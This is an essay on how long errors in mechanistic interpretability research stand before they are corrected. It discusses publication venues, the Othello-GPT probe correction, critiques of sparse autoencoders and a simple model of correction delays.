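The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 papers. In their call for papers, the organisers listed negative results among the "less standard ways" to contribute, alongside software and tutorials. They told reviewers to judge originality and novelty, so a plain replication would have struggled. Critical work could still do well, since the third prize of $250 went to a paper that statistically tested the idea that circuits explain a model's behaviour. The first prize of $1,000 went to a study of how language models represent concepts, and the second prize of $500 went to a new method for reading activations.

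Later announcements were broader still. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised "an expansive view" of what advances the field. None of the announcements required authors to label a paper as a replication or a negative result, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many corrections the workshop has accepted.

BlackboxNLP has published corrections without asking for them. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* invited work on whether explanations are faithful to a model, but did not mention replications. At least two of the 28 full papers in its *Accepted Papers* re-test earlier ideas. One examines a method that divides the credit for a model's output among the words of its input. It proves that some of the method's recent rules can give different explanations for two networks that compute exactly the same thing. The other tests the theory that multilingual models understand most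 languages by translating them internally into a dominant one, and finds only weak signs of this in a fraction of the text.

In 2026 BlackboxNLP made corrections an official category, with a special track for papers of up to six pages. Its *Call for Papers* acknowledges that such work is "typically challenging to publish" and asks for effect sizes, tests on other models and datasets, and controls such as random baselines.

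The track also has a challenge modelled on MLRC, in which participants can strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, test the method on new models or measure its success differently. BlackboxNLP encourages negative results but describes the aim as enriching earlier work, not questioning its validity. This wording may persuade more authors to cooperate, but when a baseline accounts for the whole effect, that is a reason to question the original paper's validity.

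The two workshops on failure are less suited to correcting interpretability papers. Many papers at I Can't Believe It's Not Better report that a technique did not work on a practical problem, such as finding certain binding sites on proteins. These papers save others from repeating the attempt, but there is usually no published claim for them to correct.

### Othello-GPT

One of the best-known corrections in interpretability started as a blog post and became a workshop paper. It concerned Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move turns over some of the opponent's. The network was never given the board or the rules, and learned only to predict which moves could legally come next.

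Li and colleagues trained probes to test whether the network nevertheless kept track of the board. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can also combine activations in more complicated ways. Only the nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the activations. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which suggested that the network used this information. They concluded that it stored the board in a nonlinear form.

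How a network stores a concept matters because many interpretability methods look for concepts as directions in the network's activations, and they would miss anything stored in a more complicated way. A nonlinear probe is also harder to interpret, since it may do some of the computation itself.

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found that the problem was the labels. The original probes were trained to classify each disc as black or white. A linear probe worked when it was trained instead to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

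A little algebra shows why. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. Then

$$m = c \times t$$

is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc | Next to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
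| White | White | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the network stores m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for black discs would calculate

$$s = w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

and would need s to be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the scores in the first two rows gives 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the last two also gives 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, because it can multiply m by t to recover c.

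Changing the labels removed a multiplication that the probe had been doing and left the network unchanged. The old labels would also work for a linear probe restricted to positions where Black moves next, because m and c are then the same. Othello-GPT probably uses relative colours because the rules are the same for both players, so it can work out legal moves the same way for either side.

Nanda then wrote a paper for BlackboxNLP with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written the original study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that simple vector arithmetic could control the network's behaviour. For example, shifting the activations along the direction for a square can make the network treat the disc there as the opponent's. The preprint came out in September 2023 and the published version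 in the workshop's proceedings that December.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also supports the correction. It used a different intervention and found that changing the linear representation affects the predicted move at certain layers. The network seemed to form and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

Nanda's correction left intact the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board but overturned the claim about how it does so. He got the core results in about 20 hours, though the write-up took much longer. He credits the speed partly to Li, who had released the model, data and code. The correction also contained a discovery, as did both later papers on group operations.

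### Choosing between the formats

*Distill* published its discussion exactly three months after the original paper, about as fast as the first forum post on Contrast-Consistent Search. Fixed deadlines make the other venues less predictable. ICLR took 11 weeks to decide on blog posts for 2026, but someone who missed the December deadline by a day would wait more than 14 months for a decision if the schedule stayed the same the next year. Workshops decide faster. BlackboxNLP allowed 40 days for its special track. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took 25 days in 2024 and planned 35 for 2026, but its first two submission deadlines were almost 15 months apart.

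Quick decisions leave reviewers little time to rerun experiments, but some commenters in *Distill* spent weeks on replications and new experiments. *Distill*'s editors concluded that people will put far more effort into checking a paper if it matters to them and the check counts as a contribution. This is a good argument for publishing reviews of important papers, though the editors had chosen an exceptionally popular paper.

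*Distill* and BlackboxNLP keep the best records. *Distill* gave every article a permanent identifier and a listing in Google Scholar, and BlackboxNLP's full papers enter the ACL Anthology, the standard archive for language-processing research. ICLR treated its 2022 posts as proceedings of the blog track rather than as papers in the conference proceedings. None of the three venues adds a notice to the paper being corrected.

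A non-archival workshop suits a critic who hopes to publish in a journal later, because a paper presented there can still be published elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) even invited work that the main conference had already accepted. The workshop also has a large specialist audience. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended in 2025. A full paper at BlackboxNLP cannot appear elsewhere, so that venue is better suited to a correction that is too narrow for a main conference and would otherwise never be formally published.

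*Distill* made replies part of the publication. ICLR's 2022 rules let the original authors comment on a post during review, but not vote on it. They could point out, for example, that an appendix already answered an objection. The 2026 call does not mention such comments. Workshops have no formal procedure for replies, although critics and authors may meet at a poster.

Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, also helped to write the correction, as Geiger did with the ICLR version of the critique of subspace patching. This makes the correction less independent. But researchers have little to gain from admitting an error in their own paper, so Wattenberg's co-authorship is good evidence that Nanda was right.

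## How quickly errors are caught

An error stays in circulation until four things have happened, and different incentives delay each of them:

- Someone starts to check the claim. Corrections are worth little to a career, so people who could look for errors work on new methods instead.
- The checker finishes. Few people are paid for this work, so it has to wait whenever the checker's main project needs attention.
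- The result appears where others will see it. Indifferent reviewers, yearly deadlines and fear of giving offence all lengthen this delay. So does the habit of adding a discovery to make a correction publishable. If the checker stays silent, the delay never ends.
- Later work takes the correction into account. Researchers gain little by looking for corrections to the papers they cite, and a correction may undermine their own projects. Von Hippel's finding that fewer than 3% of articles citing an original also cited its replication suggests that this delay can last for many years.

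The correction lag covers only the first three delays. A claim can be corrected within weeks and still mislead people long afterwards.

### A model of the wait

Suppose a claim is false and n research groups are able to check it. Each group checks at a rate of r times a year, and a share q of the failed checks is published. The expected wait for a visible correction is then

$$\frac{1}{nrq}\ \text{years}$$

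If 20 groups would each check the claim once in ten years, it is checked twice a year on average. If a quarter of the failed checks are published, a correction appears after two years on average. Publishing half of them reduces the wait to one year without any extra checking.

The wait can be much longer or shorter than its average. The chance that nobody has corrected the claim after t years is e^(−nrqt), which gives these results:

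| Groups, n | Checks per group per year, r | Share published, q | Expected wait | Still uncorrected after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2 years | 37% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 year | 14% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 years | 90% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 weeks | Less than 0.01% |

The third row could describe an obscure claim, and the last a field where AI agents have made checking cheap.

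In the model, an average of (1 − q)/q failed checks stay private before the first one is published. That is three when a quarter of failed checks are published and one when half are. Each group that keeps its check private has done the work of finding the error, but nobody else benefits from it.

These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured n, r or q for interpretability. The formula also assumes that groups work independently at a constant rate, that checking and publishing take no time, and that every check of a false claim reveals the error. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If a check finds the error only with probability d, the wait becomes 1/(nrqd), so a 50% chance of missing the error would turn two years into four. Poor rewards mainly reduce r and q. Poor tools and weak baselines reduce d, and can also reduce r by making checks take more work.

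### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

Sparse autoencoders are the best case for studying these delays, because hundreds of researchers used them and several teams eventually tested them in different ways. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues made one of the original claims in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic published a similar study of a small network in October. Single neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things, which was a serious problem. Both studies seemed to solve it, because many of the features the autoencoders found seemed to stand for one thing a person could name.

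Researchers then worked hard to improve sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The designs' inventors mostly measured how accurately a design could reconstruct a network's activations from a few features. This accuracy is easy to measure and improve, but it does not show that the features are the concepts the network uses.

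Few people tested whether the features were useful for anything else. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had found sparse autoencoders unhelpful on a practical task, both from 2024. In one, the features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, they worked less well than simpler methods for making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge.

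Four more checks came out between January and March 2025.

**Random networks.** In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used a common method to score how interpretable the features were. A separate language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to identify from each description which words activated the feature.

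In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced each word's input with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test was not giving everything a high score. A random network still carries information about which word it was given, and an autoencoder can detect this. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and did not become more abstract in later layers, as features from the trained models did.

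Anthropic had run a random control in 2023, and its scores separated the trained network from the random one, but that network had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks scored lower than trained ones, with the gap narrowing as the models grew. The original control was sound, but its result did not generalise to larger models. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but it does not show that they find nothing real.

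**Steering.** Researchers can steer a model by changing its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this in two of Google's open Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each task. A language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

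$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the user's question therefore gets 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

In AxBench, the best way to get a model to include a concept in its text was to ask for it, and the second best was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples. AxBench also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. One of the best detection methods simply subtracted the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test.

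The comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because they learn features without being told which concepts matter, while most of the rival methods had up to 144 labelled examples of each concept. But AI-written examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent for a full set, so someone who already knows which concept they want has little reason to do without labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on autoencoder features outperform probes trained directly on activations. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. They then added the autoencoder probe to the candidates and repeated the procedure. Picking the method before the final test prevented them from trying many autoencoders and reporting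 whichever happened to win on that test.

With plenty of data, the procedure chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. It did not help when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

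Anthropic researchers reported in October 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have access to Anthropic's dataset, but they found a likely explanation in how much of each text the probes read. When both kinds of probe read only the last word, their autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used every word, as Anthropic's had, while the ordinary probes still read only the last. When the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every word too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

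Kantamneni and Engels had nearly reached a more favourable conclusion themselves. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post, they wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their results were now "substantially more negative" than in a post they had published a few months earlier, so if they had stopped at that post, their check would have given the field the wrong answer.

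Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including new tricks for disguising a harmful request. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the test examples. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the test examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

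The team found the features useful for spotting accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as formatting. It removed these differences before the final comparison, which also helped the ordinary probes. It still decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

This is good evidence that an AI company can publish discouraging results about its own favoured method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two studies are less independent than they look. The two researchers had also helped create at least four of the eight autoencoder designs between them, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method.

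### What happened after the corrections

The checks changed what some researchers did almost immediately. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's decision to March 2025, about 18 months after the original claim. By May, Hendrycks and Hiscott were citing Google DeepMind's results as a reason to spend less on mechanistic interpretability in general. That recommendation goes well beyond the evidence, since Smith and colleagues still thought sparse autoencoders worth keeping for some purposes. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour a rival approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

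Other researchers continued to argue about whether the method had failed. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether it beats random baselines. Three months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal of AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Some of the poor results in AxBench may therefore have been due to badly chosen features. But this approach loses one of the method's main attractions, which is that it needs no labels.

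Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction too. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year the team had moved away from its long-term plan to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact. His reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the 2025 corrections don't account for the whole change.

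### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve a problem that may have been smaller than researchers thought. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an influential study of the early image-recognition network InceptionV1. It described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog-detecting neurons. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, and that nobody could therefore understand a network without first separating those concepts.

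In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread this evidence. He wrote that the car circuit was the only one of its kind he had ever seen, that no later part of the network reads the supposedly hidden car back out, and that as far as he knew nobody had published a second example. When he trained versions of the network with modern improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

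He reached a similar conclusion about language models. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He admits that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

Earlier evidence pointed in the same direction. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features can. Two of them had led the work on AxBench, and the new paper appeared at ICML that summer.

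Other researchers were quick to challenge Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University, another AxBench researcher, thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons are readable, because a list of what each part does does not explain how billions of them work together.

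In November, Goodfire published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a large open model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

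Eighteen days later, the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the first test to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction would therefore involve more neurons in a larger model. The post also points out that Goodfire had left one always-active part of its model untouched. Counting that part, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

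Anthropic's contribution came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), one of whom was in its fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

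The older observation that neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs is still correct, but what it means is now disputed. Shone and Dunlap's evidence is more convincing than Cammarata's percentages because they tested their interpretation by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They also compared neurons with other methods, as critics of sparse autoencoders had recommended. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less accurately than trained classifiers.

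### Correction lags compared

The table lists interpretability claims in order of how long they stood before someone published a correction. Some of the corrections are themselves disputed.

| Claim | Published | Correction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model needs under 8% of its neurons (Tigges and colleagues) | November 2026 | inneratom-ai, November 2026 | 18 days |
| Subspace patching can create an illusion (Makelov and colleagues) | November 2023 | Reply by the developers of DAS, January 2024 | 2 months |
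| Contrast-Consistent Search finds what a model believes | December 2022 | Roger, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 4 months |
| Othello-GPT stores the board nonlinearly | October 2022 | Nanda, March 2023 | 5 months |
| Networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices | February 2023 | Stander and colleagues, December 2023 | 10 months |
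| High interpretability scores show that autoencoders find learned features | September 2023 | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | 16 months |
| Autoencoders steer models poorly (AxBench) | January 2025 | Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026 | 16 months |
| The released ROME code matches the published method | February 2022 | Gupta and colleagues, March 2024 | 25 months |
| A circuit in InceptionV1 shows unrelated concepts packed together | March 2020 | Cammarata, October 2026 | 6 years 7 months |

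Half of these corrections took five months or less. This figure makes interpretability look faster at correcting itself than it probably is, because it leaves out errors that nobody has caught. To estimate a typical lag, researchers would have to follow a random sample of claims from publication, including those that nobody corrects.

The lag also depends on how broadly one describes the claim. Anthropic's specific result about probes lasted four months, but the general belief that autoencoder features would be useful had been spreading for over a year. Broad claims are harder to correct because one bad result on one task can always be treated as an exception. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results would not have changed their plans without the other negative studies.

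Forum posts account for three of the five fastest corrections, but they mostly dealt with questions that one person or a small team could test quickly. Stander and colleagues had to work out a new mechanism, which would have taken time in any venue. A fast correction may also get few readers. The post by inneratom-ai had a score of 1 and no comments soon after it appeared, so its 18-day lag is a poor predictor of how long people will keep quoting the original figures.

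### Missing rewards or missing tools

The sparse autoencoder errors seem to have lasted for both reasons. At first, outsiders who wanted to test the method on a large model had to train the autoencoders themselves. Google DeepMind removed much of that work in the summer of 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues all used it, and AxBench appeared about six months after its release. In this case, better tools probably sped up checking more than any change in rewards did.

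But the most important baselines were old. Statisticians have used logistic regression, the main ordinary probe in these studies, for decades. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 why interpretability researchers should test their methods on random networks, and Anthropic had already run that test on a tiny model. Heap and colleagues needed only open models and a way to score the features. A cheaper scoring method released in 2024 helped, but someone could have run a smaller version of their study in 2023.

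Rewards are a better explanation for this part of the delay. A researcher could publish a new autoencoder design by showing that it reconstructed activations better than the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues counted eight designs and two earlier negative results, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. New techniques often need several improvements before their usefulness can be tested fairly, and researchers may simply have been optimistic. Kantamneni and Engels wanted the method to succeed and were discouraged when it did not.

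The critics were also rewarded. ICML published Kantamneni and colleagues' paper within months, in its 2025 proceedings. They did the work in the MATS programme, which gave them time and an experienced supervisor. People who considered testing sparse autoencoders in 2023 could not have known that a negative result would be received so well. It may have been received so well only because the method had become famous by 2025.

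Anyone could have found the ROME bug in the public code with the tools available at the time, but people had no particular reason to look. It lasted 25 months. AI agents can now audit code with little effort, so errors like it should not last that long again. Agents might have helped less with the car circuit in InceptionV1, because the mistake was in the interpretation. Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah mistook ordinary generalisation for a way of hiding a feature, and an agent that shared their assumptions could have made the same mistake. Still, anyone could have asked for a second example of the circuit during the more than six years that the field relied on one.

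### Do important claims get checked anyway?

A commenter on Roe's *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* argued that there is less need to reward corrections if influential errors always attract critics. The commenter's example was a well-known graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which critics examined closely once people began to rely on it. The commenter suspected that the same would happen to other important findings, but allowed that many influential papers might be just below the level of fame that attracts critics.

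In the waiting-time model, fame increases n, the number of groups interested in a claim. The expected wait is 20 years for a claim that interests only two groups and one year for a claim that interests 40. Sparse autoencoders fit this pattern, since four critical studies came out within about three months once the method was widely used. Contrast-Consistent Search fits even better, because its critics arrived before most of the people who wanted to build on it.

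Roe's objection was that other researchers may have built on a claim by then. As a rough calculation, if 20 groups each spend a quarter of their time on follow-up work, they use five group-years every year. Catching the error after one year instead of two would save up to five group-years, far more than most replications take. The real saving would be smaller because not all follow-up work is wasted. Gemma Scope, for instance, was built by people who expected more from sparse autoencoders, and it later made the critical studies easier.

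Another commenter suggested that AI companies already replicate important work privately, at least in areas such as interpretability where several of them have research teams. Roe doubted that this happens much, but thought nobody outside the companies could know. He also argued that relying on companies to catch errors takes up the time of safety researchers who could be putting better methods into practice. The commenter conceded that companies might leave some misunderstandings uncorrected for competitive reasons.

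Some of this work becomes public. Smith and colleagues released results they did not think suitable for a paper, and an earlier update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team included replications and negative results for the same reason. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations replicated and extended recent work on tracing circuits in language models. The project was not an independent check, because Anthropic had produced the best-known work of this kind and some of its researchers took part, but it made code and results available for outsiders to use.

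These examples show that companies replicate more than Roe supposed, but not how often a company finds that a method fails and quietly stops using it. In the model, an unpublished check has no effect on the public wait, however good the check is. Two companies could find the same flaw without publishing it, and a student might then spend a summer rediscovering it.
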